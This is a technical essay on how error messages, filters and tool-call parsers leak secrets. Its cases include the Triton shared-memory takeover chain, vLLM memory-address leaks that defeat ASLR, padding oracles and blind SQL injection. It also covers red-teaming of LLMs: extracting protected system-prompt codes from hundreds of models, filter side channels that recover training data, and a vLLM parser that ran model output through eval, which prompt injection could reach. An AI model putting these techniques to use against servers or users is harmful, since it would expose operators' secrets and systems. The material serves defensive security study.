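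The name was useful to a remote caller mainly because Triton also offered shared memory to its clients. A client on the same machine can place an input tensor in its own memory region for Triton to read, which avoids sending the data over the network. According to NVIDIA's *Shared-Memory Extension*, the client first registers the region by sending a key (the name of the underlying memory object), an offset and a size. Later requests can use the region for inputs or outputs. The documentation requires clients to create a region before they register it, but the registration request has no field that could prove they did, and Wiz found that Triton did not check whether a key belonged to a client's region or to one of the server's own.

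A caller who had read the error message could therefore register the backend's private region. The caller could then name that region in later requests, either as the input source, which made Triton read the backend's memory as if it were a tensor, or as the output destination, which made Triton write the model's results into it. Apart from the initial oversized request, these were ordinary calls to a documented interface, so a filter for malformed requests would probably have let them through.

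The private region also holds the data structures and the queue of internal messages that the two programs use to coordinate their work. Some of these structures contain pointers, which are memory addresses that a program follows without further checks. According to Wiz, an attacker with access to the region could get to running code on the server by corrupting the structures, which would give access to memory beyond the region, or by forging internal messages. Wiz describes the takeover as potential and withheld the details of how access to the region leads to running code, so outsiders cannot check that step from the post alone.

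Another team found much the same kinds of flaws as those in Wiz's chain, which makes the claim more credible. On 3 June 2025, less than three weeks after Wiz's report, NVIDIA received a report from Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into products for prizes. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes an error message that contains sensitive information, which an attacker could combine with other flaws to run code as root, the account with full control of the system. The advisory does not quote the message, so it may or may not be the one that Wiz found. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes another flaw the same team reported, which lets a forged internal message write past the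 end of its buffer.

### A name that worked as a password

Because Triton accepted any key, a remote caller needed only the name of the backend's shared memory region to access it. Wiz points out that the design relied on such names staying private.

Guessing the name would have been infeasible, because the identifier in the published example has the format of a random UUID, which has 122 random bits and therefore about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. Letting people in because they know an unguessable name is sound in principle, and many services share documents through secret links this way. But everyone who writes code for such a system, including its error messages, then has to treat the name like a password. The programmer who wrote this message treated the name as a debugging label, which is understandable, since a string containing `shm_region` doesn't look like a password.

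The two parts of Triton were also less dangerous separately than together. A remote caller cannot open files in `/dev/shm`, so the name of the backend's region would have been almost useless to an outsider if Triton had not opened regions on clients' behalf. Triton did this with its own permissions, which covered its own private memory. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its authority for somebody who has none. Checking who owns a region would have made the leaked name nearly worthless, whereas removing the name from the message would have left the missing check in place for anyone who found the name some other way.

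Wiz reported the chain to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA acknowledged it the next day. On 4 August 2025, NVIDIA published a security bulletin and fixed the flaws in version 25.07. Wiz advised users to upgrade both the server and the Python backend.

The repair does not seem to have closed every way into the Python backend's shared memory region. *CVE-2025-23329* (2025), an entry published in September by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an attacker who identifies the region, gains access to it and corrupts it, possibly making the server unavailable. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23329* (2025) lists all versions before 25.08 as vulnerable, including 25.07. INCIBE classes the flaw as improper access control, so its entry concerns the missing check, not the error message.

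According to *Triton Inference Server Release 26.04*, NVIDIA made a broader change in April 2026 by turning client shared memory off by default, so operators who want it must enable it with a start-up option. The release notes do not link this change to the earlier attacks. Still, it prevents attackers from reaching the public shared-memory interface unless the operator enables the feature, even if error messages may still contain internal names.

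### A memory address from vLLM

vLLM, one of the inference engines in the bug study by Liu and colleagues, can serve models that accept images and video. It passes the bytes of an image to PIL, a widely used Python image library. If PIL does not recognise the format, it raises an exception, and affected versions of vLLM sent the text of that exception to the client. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source packages, gives an example:

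```
cannot identify image file <_io.BytesIO object at 0x7a95e299e750>
```

PIL's error message is meant to identify the file that failed to open, such as a damaged `holiday.jpg`. vLLM, however, keeps the image in memory in a `BytesIO` object, which has no file name, so Python inserts its default description of the object, consisting of its type and memory address. The address helps programmers tell apart two objects of the same type. Python's default description, PIL's message and vLLM's error response were each reasonable enough, but together they accidentally sent memory addresses to strangers.

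The address is valuable because of address space layout randomisation (ASLR), a defence built into all common operating systems. In many attacks on C and C++ programs, the attacker overwrites memory so that the program jumps to a function the attacker chose, often one in a standard library. To do this, the attacker has to know the function's address. With ASLR, the operating system places the program's libraries and working memory at random addresses each time the program starts. A wrong guess normally crashes the program, and after the restart the function is at a different address.

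The operating system moves each library as a block, though, so the distances between functions inside it stay the same. Distances between a library and other areas of memory may also vary far less than the positions themselves. One leaked address can therefore reveal roughly where much else is in memory. In vLLM's case, the leaked address is about 10 GB below libc, the C standard library, according to OSV. Someone who knows the address has to try only about 8 possible positions for libc instead of 4 billion.

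Security engineers usually express such numbers in bits, where *n* bits stand for 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities. Four billion is about 2³² and 8 is 2³, so the error message removes 32 − 3 = 29 bits of uncertainty. If every wrong guess crashes the server and a restart takes one minute, an attacker would need on average about 8,000 years without the leak and about eight minutes with it, even if the attacker has to ask for a new address after each restart.

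The advisory does not explain how its reporters measured these figures. The record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) repeats them, but it is not independent confirmation, because GitHub supplied its description in nearly the same words as the advisory. The real numbers probably vary with the operating system and how the program reserves memory. The conclusion doesn't require precise figures, though. If 800 positions remained instead of 8, the attacker in the example would still need only about 13 hours.

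### The second flaw in the vLLM attack

To run code, the attacker needs both the address and a flaw that lets them overwrite memory. The software that decodes video had such a flaw. vLLM decodes video with the library OpenCV, which contains a copy of FFmpeg, a collection of video decoders. That copy's decoder for JPEG2000, an image format that video frames can use, could write more data into a buffer than the buffer could hold. The excess data overwrote neighbouring memory, which could change what the program did next.

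The complete attack works only if a server offers a model that accepts video, so OSV lists other deployments as unaffected. A default installation of vLLM requires no login. According to the advisory, setting an access key does not prevent the attack, because one of the vulnerable routes processes the request before checking the key.

The vulnerable decoder code and the error text containing the address both came from libraries outside vLLM. vLLM gave these libraries files from strangers and passed the resulting error text back. Software that serves models tends to work like this because it has to accept many kinds of media, and its developers can hardly write a decoder for each. They therefore depend on the error messages of many libraries that other people wrote for local use.

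NVD published the combined flaw as CVE-2026-22778 on 2 February 2026. It affects vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1. Products that include vLLM needed their own updates. Red Hat sells several of these products and was still adding security notices to the record on 29 June.

vLLM's developers cannot make an address harmless in the way that an ownership check could make the name of a Triton region harmless. Programs need addresses, and ASLR protects a program only while outsiders do not know them. ASLR is also meant as a second line of defence against flaws that nobody has found yet. Repairing the decoder stops this attack, but a server that still discloses addresses loses most of the protection ASLR should provide against the next flaw.

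### Why the first repair missed five places

vLLM's developers dealt with the leak by writing a filter, `sanitize_message`, which removes the address from Python's description of an object and leaves the rest of the message intact. They applied it in four places in the code that answers requests in OpenAI's format. But vLLM can also answer requests in Anthropic's format and hold live speech-to-text sessions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) presents the findings of the security researcher Kai Aizen, who identified five places in this other code that still sent the unfiltered text:

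- Two were in the routes for Anthropic-style requests, one for generating a reply and one for counting the tokens in a request. A route is the function that answers requests to a particular web address.
- One was in the code that sends such a reply piece by piece as the model writes it.
- Two were in the live speech-to-text connection.

The same malformed image produced the same kind of address through the Anthropic-style interface. The speech-to-text connection could also leak one whenever an exception's text included an object's description, for example after the audio decoder failed.

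vLLM did have a safeguard that should have covered new routes automatically. Its web framework, FastAPI, lets programmers register a global exception handler, which writes the response when a route fails. vLLM's global handler applied the filter. FastAPI calls this handler, however, only when an exception leaves the route, and the Anthropic-style routes caught all exceptions themselves. In simplified form, they worked like this:

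```python
try:
    reply = await create_reply(request)
except Exception as e:
    log(e)
    return error_response(message=str(e))
```

The route first wrote the exception to the log, where the full text belongs. It then returned an error response the same way it would return a successful reply. No exception reached FastAPI, so the global handler never ran.

The speech-to-text code bypassed the handler for a different reason. It uses a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both sides can send messages at any time, and these messages do not pass through FastAPI's handlers for ordinary web requests. Global handlers also cannot replace a reply sent piece by piece with a clean error if something fails halfway, because the server has already sent the beginning. The code that produces the stream has to report the failure itself.

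A route that catches every exception looks careful, and it does keep one failed request from disturbing others. But it also creates another place where a programmer has to remember the filter. The dates in Aizen's account show how quickly such places accumulated:

- On 9 January 2026, a code change introduced the filter.
- On 15 January, another change added the Anthropic-style interface, with the raw text in its error response.
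- On 2 March, a developer added the route for counting tokens and repeated the same pattern.
- On 12 May, a reorganisation of the speech-to-text code left both of its error messages unfiltered.
- On 26 May, all five lines were still in the current version of the source code.

The developers may well have written the January interface before the filter existed, since the two changes were only six days apart. The later additions are harder to explain this way because the original flaw had been public since 2 February. Most likely, their developers copied a working pattern from nearby code, and the reviewers saw nothing unusual in it.

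### Repairing the leak a second time

Aizen suggested three remedies. The most direct was to apply the existing filter in the five places he had found. The second was to widen the filter, which matched an address only if it used lowercase letters and stood directly before the closing bracket of a standard Python description. A library that formatted its descriptions differently could therefore start the leak again. His version would replace any hexadecimal number of six or more digits that begins with `0x`, wherever it appeared. The third was to filter all error texts in middleware, code through which every outgoing response passes, so that new routes would be covered even if their developers didn't know about the problem.

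vLLM's developers repaired the flaw in a code change that both OSV and GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) link to, the latter under the flaw's own CVE number. A repair in the source code does not protect anyone who installs finished releases, though. On 11 July 2026, GitLab still had no solution to offer such users. Both databases give 0.23.0 as the last affected version, so later releases presumably contain the repair.

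The database entries are somewhat unreliable. OSV lists affected versions back to 0.0.1, although by its own description the faulty code dates from January 2026 at the earliest. A scanner that relies on the list will warn users of old versions about an interface those versions don't have. GitLab classes the flaw as CWE-532, the insertion of sensitive information into a log file, but the actual flaw was that the server included the address in its response to the client when it should only have logged it.

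Even the wider filter would match only memory addresses. It would not have removed the name of Triton's memory region, which does not begin with `0x`, and it would also miss file paths and database passwords. A filter can remove only what its author has thought of. A fixed message template avoids this problem because it never includes the exception's text.

### Two severity scores for the same leak

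OSV rates the severity of the original vLLM flaw at 9.8 out of 10 and that of the incomplete fix at 5.3, although both let a stranger obtain the same kind of address with the same kind of request. The scores follow version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines ratings of how easy an attack is and how much damage it does.

| | CVE-2026-22778 | PYSEC-2026-3408 |
|---|---|---|
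| Flaws included | Address leak and memory overflow | Address leak only |
| Attack possible over the network | Yes | Yes |
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | Low |
| Login or help from a user needed | No | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | Low |
| Loss of integrity | High | None |
| Loss of availability | High | None |
| Score | 9.8 | 5.3 |

For flaws of this type, CVSS adds a number for ease of attack to a number for impact and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. Ease of attack contributes 3.89 to both scores below. Impact is 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)), where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. Three high losses give an impact of 5.87 and a total of 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. A single low loss gives an impact of 1.41 and a total of 5.30.

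The two scores therefore differ only in impact. The 9.8 is for an attacker who can run commands on the server and read, change or delete what is there, while the 5.3 is for one who learns an address but has no known way to use it. The lower score is fair for a server with a repaired decoder, but the address would matter if someone later discovered a memory flaw, and the score cannot include that possibility.

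The severity of a leaked string is also partly a matter of judgement. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025), which covers Triton's response to an oversized request, has a score of 7.5. The scoring formula gives this number if the loss of confidentiality is rated high and every other input is the same as for the vLLM leak. The scorers may have had the rest of the attack in mind. The published description mentions a very large request and possible disclosure of information but no error message, so readers could not tell from the record alone what Triton disclosed.

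INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) rates one of the other two Triton flaws, which lets an attacker write outside the intended memory, at 8.1. NKI's *CVE-2025-23334*, an entry on a Hungarian government site, rates the other, which allows reading outside it, at 5.9. All three Triton flaws score below 9.0, where CVSS's "critical" range begins, although Wiz describes the combined attack as critical and its outcome would be as bad as that of the vLLM attack. An operator who urgently patched only flaws rated critical would have updated vLLM and ignored these three. That operator would still have been protected from Wiz's attack, but only by luck, because version 25.07 of Triton also fixed the unrelated crashes that Trail of Bits had found, which scored 9.8.

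## Inferring secrets from differences between errors

An error message can reveal a secret without containing it. For example, if a system replies "no such booking" to some reference numbers and "not your booking" to others, a caller can learn which numbers exist. Whenever a caller can tell two failures apart, they learn the answer to a yes-or-no question about whatever caused the difference. With enough answers, they may be able to work out a password or an encryption key.

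Besides their wording, two failures may differ in their status code, their length, the time they take or whether the connection stays open, and a caller can compare any of these. Even whether a program stops at an exception can leak one bit, as in CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection.

### How much one response can reveal

If a server can respond in *k* distinguishable ways, one response reveals at most log₂(*k*) bits. A server that sends one of two messages therefore reveals at most one bit, but if each message can arrive quickly or slowly, the caller can distinguish four outcomes and learn up to two bits.

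If each query returns one of *k* distinguishable responses, an attacker who makes *n* queries sees one of at most *k*ⁿ sequences of responses, and so can distinguish at most *k*ⁿ possible secrets. For example, a six-character booking reference made of letters and digits has 36⁶, or about 2.18 billion, possible values. This is slightly more than 2³¹, so an attacker needs at least 32 yes-or-no answers to be sure of finding a particular reference.

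Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure the leak as the mutual information between what the attacker sees and what the attacker wants to know. This is the average number of bits by which one response reduces the attacker's uncertainty, and it cannot exceed log₂(*k*). For a secret with *K* equally likely values, an attacker who accepts an error rate of ε needs at least

```
((1 − ε) × log2(K) − 1) / I
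```

queries, where *I* is the leak per query. The simpler formula in their abstract, log(1/ε)/*I*, cannot hold for every secret. If one response settles a yes-or-no question with certainty, a single query is enough however small ε is.

*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) describes the same limit for a conversation with a language model, where the total information leaked is at most the number of queries times the capacity of each response. It also notes that attackers who want to avoid detection may have to use queries that reveal less.

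How close an attacker gets to the limit depends on what the server's errors reveal. If an error reveals only whether a complete booking reference is right, finding a particular one can take 2.18 billion attempts. If it reveals whether each character is right in turn, 6 × 36 = 216 attempts are enough. Blaze (2003), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, quotes a correspondent as saying that guessing one position at a time makes such attacks "linear instead of exponential". He compares them to an old attack on the Tenex operating system that let people guess a password one character at a time.

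### Vaudenay's padding oracle

*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that yes-or-no answers about a message's format can be enough for an attacker to decrypt it without learning the key.

Many encryption methods work on blocks of a fixed size, often 16 bytes. If a message does not fill its last block, the sender adds padding. In the scheme Vaudenay studied, the value of each padding byte is the number of bytes added, so a message that is two bytes short gets two bytes with the value 2. The receiver decrypts the message, checks that the padding follows this rule and removes it.

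The attack works on cipher block chaining (CBC), which links each block to the one before it with the operation XOR, written ⊕. XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same byte twice cancels it out. If *y* is an encrypted block, *p* is the encrypted block before it and *D*(*y*) is what the cipher produces when it decrypts *y* alone, the original text is

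```
x = D(y) ⊕ p
```

An attacker who has intercepted the message knows *y* and *p* but not *D*(*y*). The attacker replaces *p* with a chosen block *r* and sends *r* and *y* to the server. The server computes *D*(*y*) ⊕ *r*, which is normally meaningless, and checks its padding. The attacker changes the last byte of *r* until the server accepts the padding. The decrypted block then most likely ends in 1, so the last byte of *D*(*y*) is the last byte of *r* XOR 1.

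Suppose the server accepts the padding when the last byte of *r* is 92 in hexadecimal, and the last byte of the real preceding block *p* is A4. The attacker calculates:

```
last byte of D(y) = 92 ⊕ 01 = 93
last byte of x    = 93 ⊕ A4 = 37
```

In the usual encoding of text, 37 stands for the digit 7, so the attacker has decrypted one character.

A byte has 256 possible values, so this takes at most 256 queries, and 128 on average. Occasionally the accepted padding is longer, such as two bytes with the value 2. The attacker can detect this with a few extra queries that change earlier bytes of *r*.

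For the next byte, the attacker sets the last byte of *r* so that the block ends in 2, then varies the byte before it until the server accepts two bytes with the value 2. Repeating this for every position decrypts a 16-byte block in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 queries, apart from the occasional extra checks. Guessing the whole block at once could take 256¹⁶ attempts, a 39-digit number. The attacker learns 8 bits in about 128 queries, or a sixteenth of a bit per query. This is far below the limit of one bit, but the attack is practical because the attacker can work on each byte separately.

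### Why a generic error message is not enough

The obvious repair is to send the same message whether the padding or something else is wrong. Vaudenay's survey of the protocols of the time shows why this is not always enough:

- WTLS, a protocol for mobile phones, sent padding warnings unencrypted and usually kept the session open, which made it an ideal oracle. In practice, phone networks often added another layer of encryption that an attacker would have had to get past.
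- TLS 1.0 had separate errors for bad padding and for a failed authentication code, which shows whether someone has altered a message. It ended the session after a padding error, so an attacker had only one wrong guess and a 1 in 256 chance of decrypting the last byte of a block.
- SSL 3.0, the predecessor of TLS, used one error for both failures, but Vaudenay considered it debatable whether a client could still tell them apart.
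- IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, discarded the bad message and only wrote a log entry. Vaudenay thought that even this silence could reveal one bit if the server reacted differently to a valid message.

These were analyses of published standards, and Vaudenay noted that suitable settings avoided the attack in most cases. TLS also encrypted its error alerts, so an eavesdropper could not directly read which error had occurred.

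An attacker could get around that protection by measuring how long a TLS server took to fail, without reading the alert. A server that found bad padding could stop at once, while one that found valid padding went on to calculate the authentication code, which took slightly longer. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, published an advisory about such attacks in February 2003. The usual fix was to make the server calculate the code even after finding bad padding.

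Small timing differences remained because the calculation takes longer for some message lengths than for others. Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson exploited them in the Lucky Thirteen attack, which they reported in 2013. They did not consider the attack a significant danger to ordinary users in its existing form, but it worked against software whose developers thought they had solved the problem ten years earlier.

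Status codes can more easily reveal what a generic message hides. Suppose the booking server keeps a traveller's session in an encrypted cookie and sends the text "request failed" for every problem. If it returns code 400 for bad padding and 500 for valid padding with unreadable contents, the attacker can tell from the code whether the padding was valid. Researchers have demonstrated padding oracles in real web software, including Microsoft's ASP.NET framework.

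A better repair changes the order of the checks. Vaudenay recommends that the sender pad the message first and then authenticate and encrypt it. The receiver can then check the message's authenticity before looking at the padding, and reject an altered message before the padding can affect the response. In a 2002 paper, John Black and Hector Urtubia found that several other padding schemes also failed under CBC. They also recommended authenticated encryption, which protects a message's secrecy and detects changes to it. Zully, in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, posted the paper's abstract to the same mailing list as Blaze.

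### SQL injection with and without error text

In SQL injection, an attacker submits text that a program inserts into a database query, and the database treats part of that text as commands. In an error-based attack, the attacker makes the database include stored data in its error message, which the website passes on. One response may then contain a customer's full surname.

In a blind attack, the website hides the error text, but the attacker can still add a condition to the query, such as whether the surname starts with a letter from A to M, and see whether the page loads normally. Each result halves the possibilities, so five queries identify one of 26 letters, and a ten-letter surname takes at most 50. If both pages look the same, the attacker may be able to make the database pause whenever the condition is true.

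Blind injection reveals close to one bit per query because the attacker chooses the question, whereas a padding oracle can only test one value at a time. Hiding database errors therefore slows the attack but leaves the flaw in place. Programmers can remove the flaw with parameterised queries, which send the command and the caller's text to the database separately.

### GraphQL servers that suggest field names

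The secret can also be an interface's structure. In the query language GraphQL, a client lists the fields it wants, such as a product's name and price. The server's schema defines which fields exist. Clients can request the schema through a feature called introspection, which operators often turn off on public servers.

Many GraphQL servers also help programmers who misspell a name. Adobe's *Query configuration* gives an example in which a client asks for `productz`:

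```
Cannot query field "productz" on type "Query". Did you mean "products"?
```

A caller who did not know that `products` existed now knows its name. GraphQL's official guidance, *Security*, warns that an attacker could infer an entire schema by sending many wrong field names, even when introspection is off.

PyPI's *Clairvoyance* describes a free tool that recovers schemas from servers with introspection off. Its example should take about two minutes and uses a live public server that offers facts about a cartoon series, so it mainly shows that the method is fast. But security testers also look for the problem in commercial software. A developer on GitHub reported that a penetration test had flagged the suggestions in their application even though they had already disabled introspection.

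People disagree about how serious this is. GitHub's *Field suggestion enabled* says that suggestions are not themselves a vulnerability but can help an attacker. If the server checks every caller's permissions properly, knowing a field's name should not give anyone access to its contents. But a schema can lead an attacker to an old or badly protected function they would not have thought to try.

In another discussion on GitHub, users of GraphQL.js, the JavaScript implementation, argued that anyone who disables introspection would also want to disable suggestions. One was still asking for news in 2024. Rydzinski (2026) announced a `hideSuggestions` option in *Introducing GraphQL.js v17* in June 2026 and advised operators to use it with the rule that blocks introspection. Apollo Server, another GraphQL product, has a similar option that Apollo recommends for production. According to Whizbang's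 *GraphQL Production Hardening*, HotChocolate 15 does not need such an option because its errors name only the field that the client sent and the type on which the client looked for it.

Removing the suggestion makes the attack slower but not impossible. If 1,000 field names could appear in a suggestion, one error can reveal almost 10 bits. Without suggestions, the attacker must guess a complete name and learns only whether it exists, but a list of common names such as `users` and `orders` will probably produce some matches. GraphQL's guidance also says that hiding error details and disabling introspection is not enough. It recommends an allowlist of approved queries instead, which works only if the operator also writes all the client software.

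### Reconstructing a hidden tool parameter

Validation errors can reveal a tool's structure in the same way. Suppose the booking server has a tool called `refund_booking`. Its published schema lists two parameters, `reference` and `reason`, and describes `reason` as ordinary text. The server's own code checks calls against a fuller schema that airline staff also use. In this invented example, an outside caller sends three invalid calls:

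| Relevant arguments | Error | What the caller learns |
|---|---|---|
| `reason: "x"` | `reason must be one of: cancelled, delayed, staff_override` | A special reason exists for staff. |
| `reason: "staff_override"` | `approval_level is required for staff_override` | The tool has a hidden parameter. |
| `reason: "staff_override", approval_level: "x"` | `approval_level must be an integer from 1 to 3` | The parameter's type and range. |

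The caller now knows the hidden parameter's name, its permitted values and when the server requires it. All three calls failed, so a log of completed refunds would not show them. If the server checks that the caller works for the airline, the errors have revealed only the tool's design. But if the programmer relied only on outsiders not knowing about the parameter, the caller can now issue a refund with a fourth, valid call.

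The same errors would be harmless if the public schema already listed the three reasons and the approval level. An MCP client can normally request the input schemas of a server's tools, so an error that repeats information from them helps the model correct a mistake and reveals nothing new to an attacker.

An error can leak secrets when it draws on more information than the public schema does. For example, a server may show travellers five tools and staff eight, but list all eight when anyone requests an unknown tool. Returning separate "unknown tool" and "tool not permitted" errors also reveals which hidden tools exist. The server can avoid both leaks by building its errors from the list of tools the caller may see and treating all other names as unknown.

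Error messages that list permitted values need similar care if those values come from stored data. Validation code may produce every such list in the same way, but a fixed list of cabin classes reveals only what the schema could include, while a list of every valid customer number discloses records.

### Filters that reveal training data

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) showed that machine learning systems can leak secrets through the filters around a model. One such filter compares a language model's output with its training data and blocks any word-for-word match.

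This lets an attacker use the filter to test whether a sequence is in the training data. If the model produces the sequence while an exact filter is running, the sequence was not in the data, because the filter would have blocked it. Showing that a sequence was in the data is harder, because the model may also fail to produce a sequence when it assigns it a low probability. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore repeated the sequence many times in the prompt, so that continuing the pattern became by far the most likely output. If the model still did not complete the sequence, the filter had probably blocked it.

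They demonstrated this on a deployed system, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. They tested code added at different times to tqdm, a popular open-source project that changes often. With its filter on, Copilot could reproduce all the tested code from after October 2021, which suggested that its training data ended around then. Other OpenAI models had the same cutoff date, which supports the result. Some older code also got past the filter, probably because Copilot matched text only approximately. The experiment revealed the cutoff date but no private data, because the training code was already public.

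In a laboratory experiment, Debenedetti and colleagues tested the same leak on private data. They built a filter for the open language model GPT-Neo and added to the filter 1,000 private OpenSSH keys, which people use to log in to remote computers. The model had never seen these keys. Starting from the standard first line of a key file, the researchers tested possible next pieces of text, kept those that the filter seemed to block and backtracked at dead ends.

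| GPT-Neo model size | Keys recovered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 90.3% | 376,000 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 90.0% | 338,000 |
| 2.7 billion parameters | 89.8% | 344,000 |

The success rate hardly depends on the model's size because the secret is in the filter. Training methods that stop a model from memorising individual records would not help, since the filter still compares the output with the original data.

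The attack is slow, extracting roughly a hundredth of a bit per query. At 1,000 queries a day per account, an attacker would need almost a year to extract a single key with one account, or three or four days with 100 accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated the keys' presence in the training data, so the experiment does not show that any company's filter has leaked a real key.

### Refusals that reveal other people's input

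Some filters compare each new query with earlier ones. To make an image classifier err, an attacker may submit many slightly altered copies of the same image. A filter can detect this by storing a fingerprint of every query and rejecting new queries that are too similar to stored ones. Because attackers may use several accounts, one published defence compares each query with those of all users.

A rejection can then reveal what someone else has submitted. If an attacker submits a particular photograph for the first time and the system rejects it, another user has probably submitted the same photograph or a very similar one. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with 1,000 small images that had been submitted to the system and 1,000 that had not. The attack classified all 2,000 correctly.

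Debenedetti and colleagues ran this test on a system they had built, and the attacker must already have a copy of the image. The attack could therefore confirm that someone had uploaded a known image, such as a leaked document or a picture of a particular person, but it cannot reveal an unknown one. Comparing queries only within each account would stop the leak but let attackers evade the filter by spreading their queries over several accounts. The researchers suggest that the filter could instead reject a query only after a random number of similar ones, but they did not test this.

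Language models refuse in less regular ways. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave 363 models from the online service OpenRouter a random 16-character code and instructed them to protect it and not to confirm or deny guesses. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to obtain the code.

Serpa and colleagues noticed that refusals from one model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, could reveal whether a fragment of the code was in a message. If a model reliably confirmed each additional character, an attacker would need at most 16 × 62 = 992 guesses to find a 16-character code made of letters and digits. The models were live services, but the code was artificial, and a model's refusals are less consistent than the results of a padding check. An attacker usually didn't need this indirect method, because 296 of the 363 models eventually disclosed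 the whole code.

Kaneko and Baldwin measured how many fewer queries an attacker needs when a model's interface reveals more than its answers. They tested seven models with attacks that tried to extract hidden instructions, obtain harmful output or recover deleted training text. Attackers needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the answers, about 100 when they also saw the probabilities that the model assigned to each piece of text, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. Kaneko and Baldwin did not test error codes separately, but an interface that returns a detailed reason for each refusal also gives the attacker more information per query.

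## Malformed tool calls and incomplete schemas

A model writes a tool call as text, which software must convert into a function call with values of the right types. The tool schema should specify these types, but it may omit one or name one that the software does not recognize. The software can then guess, crash, pass the unknown part on, or reject it. In 2025, one parser in vLLM handled unknown type names by running the model's text as code, another part of vLLM crashed on them, and the code editor Cursor refused to use a tool whose schema contained one.

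### From text to a typed function call

Developers train different models to write tool calls in different formats, each of which needs its own parser. *Tool Call Parsing*, in NVIDIA's documentation for its serving software Dynamo, lists JSON between tags for several Qwen models, XML-style tags for the GLM models and a custom notation for Google's Gemma 4.

Qwen3-Coder, a family of programming models from Alibaba, also uses XML-style tags. The documentation of EasyDeL, a machine learning library with its own version of the parser, shows the tool's name in one tag and each value inside a tag that carries the parameter's name. Suppose such a model books a flight with these values:

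| Parameter | Text from the model | Type in the schema | Value the tool receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| `memberNumber` | 004217 | string | `"004217"` |
| `passengers` | 2 | integer | `2` |
| `refundable` | true | boolean | `true` |

The parser extracts the call from the model's output, splits it into names and values, looks up each parameter in the schema and converts the text to the declared type. In JSON, quotation marks would show that the member number 004217 is a string. Text between tags has no such marks, so without the schema the parser can't determine whether 004217 is an identifier or the number 4217.

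GitLab (2025) describes a flaw in the vLLM parser that extracts tool calls written as Python expressions. The parser searched the model's output with a regular expression (a pattern that describes a set of strings) so complicated that an attacker could make the service very slow or unavailable. The parser read only what the model wrote, but users can often get a model to repeat text they supply.

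### A parser that ran model output as code

vLLM's developers added a parser for Qwen3-Coder in July 2025, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*. It converted common types with functions made for them, and for the rest it used Python's `eval`, which runs a string as a Python expression. In simplified form, it worked like this:

```python
if declared_type == "string":
    return text
if declared_type == "integer":
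    return int(text)
# ... other familiar types ...
try:
    return eval(text)
except Exception:
    return text
```

`eval` is convenient here because it turns the text `[1, 2]` into a list and reads Python notation that a JSON parser would reject. But an expression can also call functions, including ones that read files or start programs. If the model wrote such an expression as an argument, the server ran it with its own permissions before any tool received the call.

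OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) lists three conditions for the attack:

- The operator has turned on automatic tool calling.
- The operator has selected the parser `qwen3_coder`.
- The schema does not define the parameter's type, or the parser does not recognise it.

The flaw affects versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1. vLLM's developers fixed it in version 0.10.1.1 and disclosed it on 20 August 2025, about a month after adding the parser.

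A missing type can be deliberate, because callers of an inference server normally send the tool definitions with their prompt. An attacker could therefore supply a schema with an unknown type and ask the model to put a particular text in that parameter. The other two conditions depended on the operator, and both are met in an ordinary setup of Qwen3-Coder with tools.

The parser treated text from the model as safe to run. But whoever writes the prompt influences that text, so it should be trusted no more than the prompt. The mistake is easy to make because the model runs on the operator's own hardware and its output looks like internal data.

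Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and explains that it would be critical if the attacker did not need valid login credentials. However, a default installation of vLLM requires no login. An attacker without access to the server might also have exploited the flaw by prompt injection, for example through a web page that an agent reads, if the agent already had a tool with an undefined type. The advisory does not discuss this route.

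Modified copies of the parser also circulate separately from vLLM. One copy on Hugging Face treats a missing type as a string, so omitting the type is harmless there. However, it has no case for `array` and passes every array straight to `eval`, along with any `object` whose text is not valid JSON. A developer with a complete and correct schema would still be exposed. Red Hat's description of the original flaw mentions "complex data types", which would fit this behaviour better than the advisory's wording does.

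The copy in Hugging Face's *qwen3coder_tool_parser.py* replaces `eval` with `ast.literal_eval` and adds the comment "safer". `ast.literal_eval` accepts literal values, such as numbers, strings and lists, and raises an exception if the text contains a function call. It would have served the original purpose just as well. Upgrading vLLM does not protect people who load one of the unsafe copies themselves.

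### Guesses that change the meaning of a call

The current helper code in vLLM still guesses argument types, but it no longer runs anything. It treats a parameter without type information as a string. If the schema names a type the code does not recognize, it tries to parse the value as JSON and otherwise keeps the text. For models that write calls as Python expressions, it uses Python to parse the text without executing it and rejects arguments that are not literal values.

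A parser that guesses at the meaning of a malformed value can do harm even if it doesn't run code. In the Hugging Face copy that uses `eval`, the parser changes any boolean value other than "true" or "false" to false and only logs a warning. Suppose `book_flight` had a parameter `dry_run` for testing a booking without paying, and the model wrote "yes". The parser would change this to false, and the airline would issue a real ticket. The same copy converts the text "null" to an empty value even where the schema specifies a string, so it would erase the surname of a passenger called Null.

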